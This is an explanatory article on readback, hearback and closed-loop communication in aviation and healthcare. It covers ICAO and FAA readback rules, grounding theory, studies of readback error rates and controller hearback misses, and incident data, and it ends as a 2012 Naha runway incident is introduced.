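# Readback, hearback and closed-loop communication

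## What readback, hearback and closed loops are

In a readback, the receiver of an instruction repeats it, or its important parts, to the person who gave it. In a hearback, the sender listens to the repetition and compares it with what he or she said and meant. Pilots and air traffic controllers do this routinely over the radio, and hospital teams use a similar procedure. The purpose in both settings is to find a misunderstanding before anyone acts on it.

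Suppose a controller tells an airliner with the call sign Fastair 345 to climb to flight level 240, roughly 24,000 feet. The pilot answers, "Climbing to flight level two six zero, Fastair 345." The controller notices the wrong number and replies, "Negative, I say again, climb to flight level two four zero." The pilot repeats the corrected level, the controller listens again, and the aircraft climbs to the right height.

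The controller's opening transmission is a clearance, which authorises the aircraft to proceed under stated conditions. The pilot's answer is the readback, and it contains a readback error because it differs from the clearance in a way that matters. In the hearback, the controller listens to the readback and compares it with the clearance. A controller who let "two six zero" pass would have made a hearback error. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998) define both errors this way in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and add a third that can occur without a pilot mistake. In a Type II hearback error, the receiver correctly repeats a mistaken instruction and the sender does not notice the mistake. If the controller wanted level 220 but said 240, the pilot's correct readback of 240 is the last easy chance to notice the mistake.

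The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, prescribes a standard phrase for correcting a wrong readback, "negative I say again", followed by the correct version. In an example from ICAO's *Manual of Radiotelephony* (2007), the controller gives 1003 as the air pressure to set on the altimeter, the pilot reads back 1013, and the controller corrects it. If the error went uncorrected, the aircraft would be nearly 300 feet lower than its altimeter showed.

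A readback is a request for confirmation. ICAO's definition, reproduced in SKYbrary's *Read-back or Hear-back* (2024), gives its purpose as obtaining "confirmation of correct reception". Monan's *Readback / Hearback* (1991), written for the US scheme that collects voluntary safety reports from pilots and controllers, describes pilots who read back a clearance as asking "Did we get it right?" Without a hearback, that question goes unanswered.

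### The three-step loop

Medical teams call their version closed-loop communication. The sender speaks, the receiver repeats the message, and the sender confirms or corrects it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) teaches it in TeamSTEPPS, a teamwork course for health workers. AHRQ's *Tool* page gives two examples. In the first, a team member calls out that a patient's blood pressure is falling, from 90/60 to 80/48. A colleague repeats the direction and both readings, and the first speaker says "Correct." In the second, a physician orders amoxicillin by phone, 875 mg every 12 hours for 7 days. The nurse writes the order into the chart and reads it back as a question, and the physician says "Correct."

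The spoken order or finding is the call-out. The receiver's repetition is the check-back, a name that AHRQ also stretches over the whole exchange. Set beside the radio procedure, the steps line up:

| Step | Air traffic control | Medical team |
|---|---|---|
| Sender speaks | Clearance or instruction | Call-out |
| Receiver repeats | Readback | Check-back |
| Sender compares, then confirms or corrects | Hearback: usually silence if the readback is right, "Negative, I say again" if it is wrong | "Correct", or a correction |

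The structure is the same, but the last step differs. In ICAO's specimen exchanges, a correct readback ends the conversation, and the controller speaks again only to correct an error. According to SKYbrary, most flight crews therefore take silence as confirmation, which Monan warns them against doing. The pilot cannot tell whether a silent controller checked the readback and found it correct or missed it because a telephone was ringing. In the medical loop, the receiver has a definite word to wait for. Saying it takes a little time, which is scarce on a busy frequency, and a tired physician can say "Correct" without having compared anything. But a nurse who doesn't hear it knows the loop is still open.

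### Common ground and grounding

Psychologists who study ordinary conversation have worked out why repeating somebody's words should help. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, begin by criticizing earlier theories, most of which assumed that a speaker adds something to a conversation simply by saying the right sentence at the right time. In their example, Ann tells Bob "She's leaving," meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may not hear her, or may hear "She's sleeping." He may also hear every word but think Ann means Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. In each case, Ann and Bob now hold different beliefs about what she told him, and whatever they say next builds on that difference.

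A speaker and listener's common ground is what they both know and know that they share. Grounding is the process of adding to it. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) treats something as grounded once both people believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Understanding is never perfect, and a telephone number must be understood more exactly than gossip. ICAO applies the same principle to radio communication by making its readback requirement stricter where a misunderstanding could be more serious.

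In Clark and Schaefer's model every contribution to a conversation has two phases. During the presentation phase the speaker offers an utterance, on the assumption that evidence of a certain strength, if it comes back, will justify believing that the listener has understood. During the acceptance phase the listener gives evidence, on the assumption that the speaker will draw that conclusion from it. The listener can be in any of four states:

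- he or she did not notice that the speaker said anything;
- noticed, but did not hear the words correctly;
- heard the words correctly, but did not understand what the speaker meant by them;
- understood what the speaker meant.

Both parties want the message to be understood, and most problems with readbacks arise when it is heard correctly but not understood.

Clark and Brennan add that speakers look for positive evidence of understanding as well as signs of misunderstanding, because relying only on the latter would often mean accepting things on very little justification. Clark and Schaefer sort positive evidence into five kinds, graded roughly from weakest to strongest. The weakest is continued attention, in which the listener keeps looking at the speaker and shows no puzzlement. The second is starting a relevant next turn, such as answering a question. The third is acknowledgement, such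 as a nod or an "uh huh". The radio equivalent is "Roger", which ICAO defines as meaning only "I have received all of your last transmission". The fourth is demonstration, in which the listener shows what he or she has taken the speaker to mean, for example by paraphrasing it. The strongest is display, in which the listener repeats the speaker's words verbatim, as in a readback.

That ranking needs some care because, as Clark and Schaefer observe, a paraphrase shows what the listener understood, while a verbatim repetition shows what the listener heard. The difference is slight for a book number but large for a word with two senses. In one conversation recorded in the paper, a speaker asks who evaluates a property, and the other answers that the surveyor for the building society does. The asker had meant who decides the price at which the property goes on the market, and says so straight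 away. The answer, a relevant next turn and so nominally one of the weaker kinds of evidence, had exposed the misunderstanding. If the listener had merely repeated "who evaluates the property?" word for word, the asker would have had no reason to object.

When one person gives evidence of understanding, the other has to hear and accept it, which could seem to require endless confirmations. Clark and Schaefer argue that people expect each acceptance to need weaker evidence than the one before it. In their example, one person gives a book's identification number, "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the other says "thanks very much". The second person accepts the number by repeating it, the first accepts the repetition by saying "yes", and the second accepts the "yes" simply by moving on to thanks. Without the thanks, this exchange has the same form as the medical loop,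 so the protocol makes compulsory something people already do in ordinary conversation.

Radio practice moves down the scale faster, from a verbatim readback straight to silence. Silence might be good enough face to face, where a partner who is visibly listening still gives evidence of understanding, but a controller's silence on a radio frequency provides no such evidence.

### Least collaborative effort

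People do not repeat everything they are told, because doing so would take too much effort. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argued that partners in a conversation try to minimise their joint effort, the work both do from the start of a contribution until both accept it. This principle of least collaborative effort explains some habits that look sloppy if we consider only the speaker. Speakers often say something rough and let the listener ask, because a perfect sentence would take more work overall. They also prefer to fix their own mistakes, since a correction by the listener usually takes extra turns.

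On the same principle, people save verbatim repetition for when the exact words matter. Clark and Brennan describe calls to British directory enquiries, where customers repeated the telephone number more than 70% of the time. The operators always broke numbers of seven or more digits into groups short enough to remember.

The effort needed to give each kind of evidence of understanding depends on the medium. In the face-to-face conversations that Clark and Schaefer examined, listeners to long turns said "yes" or "m" after a median of nine words, often while the other person was still talking. A pilot and a controller who take turns on one frequency cannot do that, and they cannot see each other nod. All the checking has to wait until the transmission ends, and a full readback is then a fairly easy way to do it all at once.

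A readback takes more effort than "Roger". When the frequency is crowded, the pilot and controller are both tempted to settle for the shorter reply, just when a mistake is most likely to go unnoticed. This is a good reason to have a rule rather than let them judge how much to read back. ICAO lists items, including flight levels, that pilots must always read back.

### Five things a sender may want to know

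"Did you understand?" bundles together several questions that can have different answers. The controller who says "climb to flight level two four zero" may want to know any of the following:

1. that the words arrived;
2. that the pilot has retained them;
3. that the pilot has taken them in the intended sense;
4. that they were the words the controller meant to say;
5. that the right action will follow.

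A verbatim repetition directly tests only whether the words arrived. A controller who hears "two four zero" come back knows that "two four zero" got through. The repetition gives less direct evidence about the other four, and the amount varies among them.

A readback tests retention only over the few seconds between hearing and speaking. A pilot can repeat a level perfectly and forget it during the next transmission. Writing it down partly prevents this, and ICAO asks controllers to pass clearances slowly because pilots need to write them down. In AHRQ's telephone example, the nurse enters the order in the chart before reading it back, so the physician is checking a record that will remain after the call.

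The intended sense is harder to confirm, because the same words can have two meanings. The wording of the readback can help. Cardosi and colleagues compare "Climbing to 250" with "Roger 250". The controller can tell from the first reply that the pilot took 250 as an altitude, but in the second it could equally be a heading, an altitude or a speed. Saying "climbing" shows how the pilot is using the number, which is a small step from display towards demonstration. A larger step is teach-back, in which the receiver explains the message in their own words and the sender checks the explanation.

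A pilot usually cannot tell whether the controller said what he or she meant to say. The readback gives the controller a chance to hear the instruction again and catch a mistake. ICAO counts this among the purposes of the procedure, and Cardosi and colleagues emphasize it. But if the controller checks the readback against memory of the sentence just spoken, a mistake that the pilot repeats accurately will always pass. Cardosi and colleagues therefore advise controllers to check it against their notes on the flight strip, where they record each aircraft's clearances, though this helps only if the strip is correct.

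A correct repetition also does not show that the right action will follow. In ICAO phraseology, a promise to act is "Wilco", short for "will comply", while "read back" asks only for the message to be repeated exactly as received. The call sign at the end of a readback lets the controller identify which crew is about to act, and so gives a chance to stop an aircraft that has accepted another's clearance. But the controller cannot tell from it what level the crew will enter into the autopilot. Accidents have followed readbacks that were correct in every word, and a controller who has heard a correct one may learn of a wrong action only when the aircraft's track or altitude on the radar display begins to depart from the clearance.

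## Issuing a clearance and reading it back

Pilots do not have to repeat everything a controller tells them. In Annex 11, its standards for air traffic services, ICAO requires them to read back the safety-related parts of any clearance or instruction they receive by voice, and it names the items that always count. SKYbrary reproduces the list:

- route clearances;
- anything that tells the pilot to use a runway or stay off it: landing, taking off, entering, crossing, stopping short of it, or backtracking (taxiing along it against the direction of traffic);
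- the runway in use, altimeter settings, transponder codes, levels, headings and speeds;
- transition levels, at which a descending crew changes its altimeters from the standard pressure setting to the local one.

The pilot can either read back any other instruction or acknowledge it in a way that shows he or she has understood and will comply. "Roger", "Wilco" or "Copied" is not enough for the items on the list. The controller must then listen to the readback and correct any discrepancy immediately. ICAO repeats these requirements in Doc 4444, its procedures for air traffic management.

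US rules leave more up to the pilot. *Radio and Interphone Communications*, part of the FAA order (7110.65) that US controllers work by, requires controllers to make sure that pilots acknowledge every clearance and instruction, and to check whatever pilots read back. This part of the order requires controllers to insist on a readback only for hold-short instructions, which tell the pilot to stop before a runway or some other point.

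The Aeronautical Information Manual, the FAA's guide for pilots, lists further readbacks, mostly as recommendations. According to the FAA's 2026 handout *VFR Pattern ATC Readbacks*, pilots should read back altitude assignments and restrictions, vectors (controller-assigned headings) and runway assignments. A controller writing for the aviation site AVweb notes that a few pilots answer only "Wilco" because they consider the manual "non-regulatory". The controller warns them that investigators have often cited a failure to follow the manual's recommendations after incidents and accidents.

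| Item | ICAO | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-short instruction | Pilot must read back | Controller must obtain a readback |
| Altitude, heading, assigned runway | Pilot must read back | Manual recommends a readback |
| Speed, altimeter setting, transponder code, route clearance | Pilot must read back | Outside the manual's three main categories |

The FAA has changed its rules for acknowledging clearances more than once. In 2008, the FAA's *Acknowledgement of Altitude Clearances and Altitude Read Back* gave controllers new procedures for altitudes, citing a "sudden rise in operational errors and pilot deviations". A later FAA notice, no longer current, let pilots acknowledge most clearances with "Wilco", "Roger" or "Affirmative".

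### Clearances sent as text

ICAO's list applies to instructions "transmitted by voice". Over the oceans and in much high-level airspace, controllers can also send clearances as text by data link. The message appears on a cockpit display, and the crew selects a standard reply, normally WILCO if they will comply or UNABLE if they cannot. They do not type the clearance back, so the normal reply is WILCO alone, which ICAO does not accept as a readback by radio.

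This is reasonable if the main danger is mishearing. Nobody can mishear a text, and the crew can reread it later. The system also sends it to one aircraft, so another crew cannot accept it by mistake. Cardosi and colleagues, writing in 1998 about data link as a future technology, expected these benefits but pointed out that a controller could still send a message to the wrong aircraft and a pilot could still transpose digits while reading it.

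A WILCO doesn't help the controller notice either mistake. A crew that reads 310 as 130 sends the same reply as a crew that reads it correctly. If the controller typed 240 but meant 220, the crew doesn't say "two four zero" back. The controller can still check the sent text, but has to think of doing so, whereas a spoken readback comes even if the controller doesn't suspect a mistake.

### How often pilots read back

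On the radio, US pilots read back much more than the rules oblige them to. These are the shares of controllers' messages that got a full or a partial readback in five sets of recordings:

| Recordings | Full readback | Partial readback |
|---|---|---|
| Control towers, early 1990s | 28% | 37% |
| Approach and departure control, reported in 1996 | 60% | 26% |
| Approach and departure control, 2003–04 | 83% | 8% |
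| En route centres, reported in 1993 | 71% | 12% |
| En route centres, 2006 | 81% | 9% |

The tower figures come from 48 hours of tape at ten airports. Pilots there answered another 27% of messages with an acknowledgement such as "Roger", and 7% with just a click of the microphone. The share of full readbacks was low partly because many tower messages are short. Pilots read back only 8% of messages with a single piece of information, such as "contact ground", but 75% of those with five.

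*The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) drew the 2003–04 figures from about 50 hours of recordings at the five busiest US terminal radar facilities, which handle aircraft climbing away from airports or descending towards them. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) covered five en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. Both papers found more full readbacks than Cardosi's surveys had in the 1990s, though even their newest recordings are now twenty years old. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the facilities were not all the same and the later recordings came only from busy periods. However, pilots would normally give shorter replies on a busy frequency, which makes the increase harder to attribute to the choice of recordings.

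### How much to put in one message

A pilot has to remember a clearance long enough to repeat it, write it down or set it on the instruments. Prinzo and colleagues explain that words held in memory begin to fade after about two seconds unless the listener rehearses them, and that new words can overwrite old ones. Longer clearances should therefore cause more errors.

On en route frequencies, longer clearances lead to more miscommunication. In a 1993 survey of 48 hours of tape, Cardosi counted any readback error or request for a repeat as a miscommunication. Cardosi and colleagues give the rate as 1–3% for clearances with one to four pieces of information and 8% for those with five or more. The long clearances made up only 4% of the messages but accounted for 26% of the readback errors, so a pilot was roughly eight times as likely to make an error reading back a long clearance as a shorter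 message.

The tower tapes showed almost none of this. Among 8,444 messages there were 19 readback errors. The error rate stayed below 1% at every message length except eight pieces of information, where four errors brought it to 1.8%. Messages with nine or more pieces had no errors. With so few errors overall, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. There is also good reason to expect a smaller effect, as Cardosi and colleagues think the pilot's familiarity with the airport matters a great deal. A pilot who has taxied from the same gate many times can remember four taxiways as one route. The pilot has probably heard the runway in use on the airport's recorded broadcast, and may have just heard the controller give the aircraft ahead the same instructions. The number of pieces of information in the message therefore overstates how much this pilot has to remember.

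Prinzo's approach and departure recordings contain many more errors to work with. The team counted the topics in each message (an altitude is one topic, a heading another) and checked the readbacks against them:

| Topics in the message | Messages followed by a faulty readback |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6.1% |
| 3 | 8.5% |
| 4 | 25.7% |

The effect of transmission length appeared only in approach control, where crews are setting up to land. Even there, one pilot read back every instruction after a controller gave the crew a heading, a distance, an altitude to hold until a named point, an approach clearance and a speed in a single transmission.

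These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers counted as an error. Prinzo's team checked for missing words as well as wrong ones, and found faults in about 6% of readbacks in the approach and departure recordings. With more lenient scoring that accepted partial numbers and some missing words, the figure was 1.3%. In the en route recordings, about 71% of readbacks had some fault, but in most of these the pilot had only left something out, nearly always a word such as "point" or "flight level". Only 4% contained a wrong or transposed item. The 4% figure is a better starting point for judging the risk of aircraft flying to the wrong place, although a missing word is sometimes dangerous too.

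Message length affects the two kinds of fault differently. In the en route recordings, more words and digits in a message made pilots leave more out, but did not measurably increase wrong or transposed items. Adding topics increased both omissions and errors.

Estival and Molesworth, in *Errors in air-ground pilot communication* (2020), found something similar under controlled conditions. They had 17 pilots each fly eight short flights in a simulator, with a chance to transmit about every 30 seconds. The flights came in pairs, one easier and one harder. In one pair, the controller's messages contained at most three items in the easier flight and at least four in the harder one. With the longer messages, the share of pilots' calls that contained an error rose from 41% to 59%, and the share of numerical items they got wrong rose from 4% to 10%. Pilots also left out more words, but not more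 numbers.

For example, on the harder flight, the controller told a pilot to contact Wilton on 126.7, track 110 and climb to 5500. The pilot apparently mixed the track into the radio frequency and read back "Climb to 5500 and contact 110.1".

The error rates in this experiment are far higher than those on the field tapes, and they don't measure how often pilots make errors in real flying. Estival and Molesworth counted a missing call sign as an error, and also a failure to respond to information about other traffic. Their pilots, some of them students, knew they could not collide with anything. The comparison between paired flights is more informative than the totals, though 17 pilots is a small group.

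Cardosi and colleagues advise controllers to give no more than four instructions in a transmission. Prinzo and colleagues, after the en route study, suggest no more than three topics, with route clearances sent on their own. Controllers have a reason to resist these limits, because on a crowded frequency they sometimes combine instructions to save transmissions, but they save less if the pilot then needs a correction. Controllers can also try to save time by giving instructions to several aircraft without pausing. The pilots then have no opportunity to read back, and each has to remember an instruction while listening to those for other aircraft.

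### Speed and emphasis

Cardosi and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which the same controller gave the same complex clearances at two speeds. The share of instructions that led to a readback error or a request for a repeat rose from 5% at 156 words a minute to 12% at 210. A newscaster speaks at about 180. Cardosi and colleagues learned of the result through personal communication and do not say how many pilots took part, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

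In Estival and Molesworth's simulator, faster speech did not increase the overall share of faulty calls, which went from 44% to 41%. The slow controller averaged about 90 words a minute, with pauses between items, and the fast one about 160, without pauses. That fast pace was roughly the pace of the slow controller in the laboratory. Perhaps pilots cope well up to about that speed and badly beyond it, which would reconcile the two results. Estival and Molesworth report that ICAO recommends speaking at no more than 100 words a minute.

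Slowing down adds less time than a busy controller might think. A thirty-word clearance takes about nine seconds at 210 words a minute and under twelve at 156. Over a hundred clearances, the extra three seconds add up to five minutes, which is probably longer than the seven extra repeats at the faster rate would take. The better reason to speak slowly is that some of the additional errors at the faster rate will go unnoticed.

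Pilots tend to hear what they expect, so they can easily miss a change from what the controller told them earlier. On one of the tower tapes, a controller told a crew to "change runway, one six left, cleared to land", and the pilot read back "cleared to land one six right". The controller had paused before the change but had not stressed it. To emphasize a change, Cardosi and colleagues recommend saying the changed item twice, as in "clear to land runway 23 right, that's 23 right."

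Names need similar care. About two thirds of en route pilots' requests for a repeat concerned messages containing the name of a navigation point or control facility. Prinzo and colleagues suggest that controllers repeat such names and spell them if necessary, as in "Cleared direct COBAD" followed by the five letters.

### Language

Estival and Molesworth tested eight native speakers of English and nine non-native speakers. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, they had found errors in 37% of the native speakers' transmissions and 49% of the non-native speakers'. The gap closed when the task was routine, such as arriving at the local airfield, and when messages were so dense that everyone struggled.

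When speech was faster, less qualified pilots made a larger proportion of outright mistakes than more qualified ones among native speakers, but a smaller proportion among non-native speakers. Estival and Molesworth suspect that inexperienced non-native speakers kept quiet when they were unsure. The statistical evidence is marginal, and splitting 17 people four ways leaves as few as two in a group. If they are right, few wrong readbacks from such pilots would be weak evidence that they had understood, though a controller can at least notice silence more easily than a wrong digit.

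Native English speakers also cause problems. In the en route recordings, American pilots and others sometimes read back the frequency 119.0 as "nineteen zip" or "nineteen nothing", which a pilot with limited English might not recognise. In the approach recordings, some pilots said "three point five" for an altitude of 3,500 feet, and one flying for a foreign airline said "two zero hundred" for a speed of 200 knots. Estival and Molesworth conclude that native speakers also have to learn the restricted language of the radio, because ordinary fluency isn't enough.

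### What the pilot should say

The best argument for including the noun with the number is a controller's report to the US voluntary reporting scheme, which Cardosi and colleagues reproduce. The controller was handling more than 17 aircraft and told aircraft X to turn left to heading 270. X answered, "Roger 270". The controller then told aircraft Y to turn left and fly heading 270 because of other traffic. Y answered, "OK, leaving 310 for 270."

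Y's crew took 270 as a flight level and began to descend, while the controller thought the aircraft was turning from a heading of 310 degrees to 270. The aircraft lost the required separation from other traffic.

X's "Roger 270" was ambiguous but harmless. Y's longer reply caused the problem because both of its numbers made sense as headings and as flight levels. The controller had said "heading", but that did not prevent the misunderstanding. The readback needed to include the noun too. If Y had said "descending to flight level 270", the controller would have known immediately that something was wrong. Pilots commonly use "leaving" for altitudes, so the word was a clue, but a controller who has just assigned a heading expects to hear about a heading. SKYbrary lists this kind of mistake, in which a pilot takes a heading of 280 as flight level 280, among the known effects of expectation.

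Clipped readbacks like this are common. *Excess Words, Partial Readbacks Score High in Analysis of Pilot-ATC Communication Errors* (Koenig, 1997) quotes one from an earlier study of approach-control tapes: "One seventy, for six, twenty-one twenty". The 170 could be a speed or a heading, "for six" probably means descending to 6,000 feet, and 2120 is part of a call sign. A controller who remembers the instruction can decode the readback, but mostly by assuming that the pilot understood the instruction.

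The Australian rules that Estival and Molesworth used for scoring allow a pilot to read back only the number, so a pilot told to climb to 4500 can correctly answer "4500". That number can't be a heading, because headings stop at 360. But "270" could be a heading or a flight level, so a rule that asks only for the number works better at some altitudes than at others.

Including the call sign also helps the controller notice when the wrong aircraft has taken an instruction. Prinzo and colleagues found four such cases in the approach and departure recordings. In one, the controller assigned an altitude to flight 283, and flight 253, from another airline, acknowledged it. The controller noticed and corrected the mistake at once. In another, a crew accepted a new radio frequency meant for a different flight of the same airline, and switched to it before the controller could stop them. Pilots in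 these recordings also rounded their call signs, so that 528 became 520, which defeats the purpose of including them. When two similar call signs are on the frequency, Cardosi and colleagues advise pilots to say theirs both before and after the readback.

A pilot who answers with only the call sign identifies the aircraft but does not show what he or she heard. In another report that Cardosi and colleagues quote, a first officer asked to fly direct to the navigation point EMF. The controller said "unable, direct EMF". The other pilot heard "when able, direct EMF", which means nearly the opposite. The first officer replied with only the flight number, so the controller had no reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

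A pilot who is unsure of a clearance should ask, using a phrase such as "say again" or "confirm the heading". Cardosi and colleagues tell pilots never to read back a best guess, which is tempting because it sounds competent and seems to leave the checking to the controller. A guess sounds just like a confident readback, so the controller has no cue to listen more carefully. On the tapes Cardosi's team reviewed, controllers corrected only about two thirds of the readback errors.

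## How controllers and software catch readback errors

The two-thirds figure comes from recordings of US radio frequencies in the 1990s. Researchers listened to en route centres, approach and departure control, and two positions in airport towers: local control, which handles take-offs and landings, and ground control, which directs taxiing aircraft. Cardosi and colleagues, who compiled the results, report that fewer than 1% of controllers' transmissions led to a readback error. Controllers transmit so often that this came to almost one error an hour on a single frequency.

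The share of these errors that controllers corrected varied a lot from one kind of frequency to another:

| Frequency | Readback errors that the controller corrected |
|---|---|
| En route | 89% |
| Tower (local control) | 63% |
| Approach and departure | 60% |
| Ground control | 50% |
| Average | 66% |

The average seems to weight each kind of frequency equally, because the plain mean of the four percentages is 65.5%. The share of all errors that controllers corrected could be higher or lower, depending on how many errors came from each kind.

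### Small numbers on the tapes

The tower percentage comes from only 19 readback errors, of which controllers corrected 12, in the tower study that Cardosi wrote for the FAA. A standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 41% to 81%, so we can't tell from these tapes whether tower controllers did better than approach or ground controllers. En route controllers may have done better than tower controllers, since their 89% correction rate lies outside that range, but the en route tapes also had few errors.

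One scoring decision changed the tower figure by three percentage points. A controller told an aircraft that had just landed on runway 29 right to cross runway 29 left. The pilot read back "29 right" and the controller did not object. Cardosi treated this as a slip of the tongue and left it out, because an aircraft can hardly cross the runway it has just landed on. Including it would have made the count eight missed errors out of 20 instead of seven out of 19.

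Most of the seven missed errors involved taxi instructions. Three came after the tower controller ended a transmission by telling the pilot to contact ground control, and the controller may have already moved on to the next aircraft. In another case, the controller cleared an aircraft to take off from runway 12 and fly a heading of 135. The pilot read back "heading one two zero", and the controller later had to correct the aircraft's course.

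Pilots on the same tapes asked for a repeat 78 times, about four times as often as they made a readback error. Each request settled a doubtful item before the controller had to check it. In the hearback, controllers therefore deal mostly with mistakes that the pilot did not suspect or chose not to ask about.

The European researchers Jameel and Helmke (2023), in *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII*, estimate that the readback error rate is 1–4% and that controllers miss 40–60% of the errors, compared with an average of 34% on the US tapes. Some of the difference could come from how strictly errors are scored, which changed the error rate in Prinzo's recordings more than fourfold. Strict scoring counts many trivial differences that a sensible controller lets pass, so it can raise both the number of readback errors and the share that go uncorrected.

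### What incident reports add

The tapes contain too few errors to explain why controllers miss them, and they don't reveal what a controller was doing or thinking at the time. Cardosi and colleagues therefore turned to the US voluntary reporting scheme. They searched for reports of communication problems from July 1991 to May 1996 and found 504. They kept the 386 that described a misunderstanding between pilot and controller in enough detail and did not involve faulty equipment. Pilots had written about three quarters of them. The reports contained 407 errors:

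- in 47%, the pilot read the clearance back wrongly and the controller did not correct it;
- in 25%, the pilot gave no readback;
- in 18%, the controller missed his or her own mistake, a Type II hearback error;
- the other 10% were of other kinds, such as a pilot misunderstanding a clearance.

The scheme receives mostly readback errors that controllers failed to correct, because a corrected error usually leaves nothing to report. The 47% is therefore not the share of readback errors that controllers miss, or a rate of any kind. Pilots who report also get limited immunity from penalties, which makes a report more attractive after a deviation that the authorities might pursue. The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center's *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, the study of ground-control tapes, calls incident reports "a biased sample" for this reason.

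On the tapes, pilots were less likely to read back an altitude incorrectly than any other kind of information, yet altitudes accounted for 47% of the uncorrected readback errors in the reports. Altitude errors are more likely to be reported because a pilot who climbs to a wrong altitude may come close to another aircraft, while one who dials a wrong radio frequency usually reaches nobody, or the wrong controller, and has to ask again. The reports are therefore better evidence of which uncorrected errors cause trouble than of how often pilots and controllers make them.

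European incident data have the same limitation, but they give some idea of which US findings hold elsewhere. van Es (2004), in *Air-ground Communication Safety Study*, analysed 444 incidents from January 2002 to August 2003 for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. He chose incidents relevant to Europe and included only commercial aircraft with a take-off mass of at least 5,700 kg. Unlike Cardosi's team, he kept equipment faults:

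| Type of problem | US reports, 1991–96 | European study, 2002–03 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readback, not corrected | 47% | 31% |
| No readback | 25% | 3% |
| Type II hearback error | 18% | 5% |
| Loss of communication | not a separate category | 20% |
| Equipment problem | left out | 18% |
| Other | 10% | 24% |

Excluding equipment problems and losses of communication, uncorrected readbacks make up about half of the European incidents, close to the US share. Missing readbacks make up about 5%, far below the US figure. ICAO's stricter readback rules could be one reason, and the absence of light aircraft from van Es's sample could be another.

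Even two European collections made a few years apart can differ greatly. In van Es's sample, the wrong aircraft accepted a clearance in 70 of the 444 incidents, or 16%. EUROCONTROL's next study covered 535 incidents from October 2004 to March 2005, and the Flight Safety Foundation (2006) puts the figure for that study at 2%. Altitude deviations fell from 21% to 7%. Changes in who reported, and what they reported, are a more likely explanation than such a large change in European flying in two years.

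Van Es estimates that communication problems led to 1.4 reported incidents per 10,000 flights. If a single US frequency produced nearly one readback error an hour, almost all readback errors must go unreported, either because someone corrects them or they do no harm.

### Expectation and workload

More than 99% of the readbacks controllers hear are correct. Cardosi and colleagues think this is the most basic reason for hearback errors. Controllers expect to hear the words they have just spoken, and usually do, so they miss the occasional wrong digit. The pilots in the previous section's examples misheard clearances for the same reason, but a controller's expectation is in one way stronger because the controller chose the words.

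An Australian incident that van Es describes shows how a listener's expectation can fill in an unclear word. Two Boeing 737s were flying in opposite directions between Brisbane and Darwin. A Darwin controller approved flight level 350 for one of them and passed the level to controllers in Brisbane, who thought it was 390 and read back "three niner zero". The signal lost clarity on "niner", and the Darwin controller heard the expected "five" and missed the error. Near Mount Isa, the crew of one aircraft became aware of the other at the same level and took avoiding action.

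A heavy workload makes readback errors harder to catch. During a readback, a controller may already be planning the next transmission or working out how to keep two aircraft apart. One controller missed an error while listening to a supervisor and briefing the colleague who was taking over the position. Another complained of losing certification after an error during a rush, writing, "I miss one readback out of probably 100".

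Correcting one error can also distract a controller from another. In heavy traffic, a controller who was training a colleague told an aircraft to climb to 10,000 feet and to turn when passing 3,000. The pilot read back "13" instead of 10,000 and "2" instead of 3,000. The controllers noticed the "2" but not the "13".

Similar call signs are the most common cause mentioned in the 386 reports (15% of reports), followed by pilot expectation (13%) and controller workload (11%). These figures probably understate how often expectation matters. Many reports of uncorrected readbacks name no cause, and Cardosi and colleagues suspect that the controller's own expectation seemed too obvious to write down. People also have trouble reporting this kind of error, because someone who heard the expected word doesn't remember hearing anything else.

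Cardosi and colleagues consider it useless to tell conscientious controllers to pay more attention. Cardosi's tower study offers a more practical idea from a contributor to the reporting scheme, which is to put wrong readbacks into the traffic scenarios that controllers practise on. Trainees would then have far more errors to find than they would hear in ordinary work, but the habit of listening for them might not last after months of almost entirely correct readbacks.

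### When the wrong aircraft answers

A pilot can repeat an instruction correctly even though it was meant for another aircraft. If the controller assigned 6,000 feet and hears "6,000 feet", checking the altitude won't reveal the error. Only the call sign differs, and controllers are used to hearing wrong call signs.

On the tower tapes, pilots answered 81 times, in about 1% of messages, with a call sign different from the one the controller had used. In slightly more than half of these cases, neither side corrected the difference, and they kept using different call signs. Most corrections were indirect, and usually the controller switched to the pilot's version. The differences were nearly always harmless because the controller could also identify the aircraft by its position and the pilot's voice.

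The other call sign belonged to an aircraft on the frequency in only one of the 81 cases. In that case, Flights 218 and 1018 of the same airline were approaching the same runway. The controller cleared the nearer aircraft to land, but the crew of the one behind accepted the clearance. Either the nearer crew never acknowledged it or another transmission blocked their reply, but they landed safely. The crew behind later reported that they were on final approach.

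Similar call signs matter much more in the incident reports. Of the 68 reports in which the wrong aircraft accepted a clearance, 54% mentioned similar call signs. So did three of the seven reports of near mid-air collisions, though that is a tiny sample. Controllers had warned the crews about the similarity in only one of the 56 reports that involved similar call signs. This doesn't prove that warnings work, because the reports leave out both the confusions that warnings prevented and the many times when nobody gave a warning and nothing happened.

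Controllers sometimes decide that a warning is unnecessary because things have gone well so far. One controller gave several clearances to each of two similarly named flights without confusion, and took this as a sign that each crew knew about the other. The aircraft later lost the required separation. Another controller had already caught one mix-up and assumed that the pilots "would not make the same mistake again", but they did.

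Of the 55 Van Es incidents with more than one consequence, 35% involved both a clearance accepted by the wrong aircraft and an altitude deviation. The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center recommends that pilots wait for the complete call sign before acting on an instruction they were expecting. This adds a check before the readback that doesn't depend on a busy controller.

### A wrong readback at Naha

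On 5 July 2012, an airliner taxied onto the runway at Naha, Okinawa, as another was coming in to land. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2015) gives an unusually detailed account of how a controller missed a readback error. Investigators had recordings of two radio frequencies, data on both aircraft's movements, and statements from the crews and controllers.

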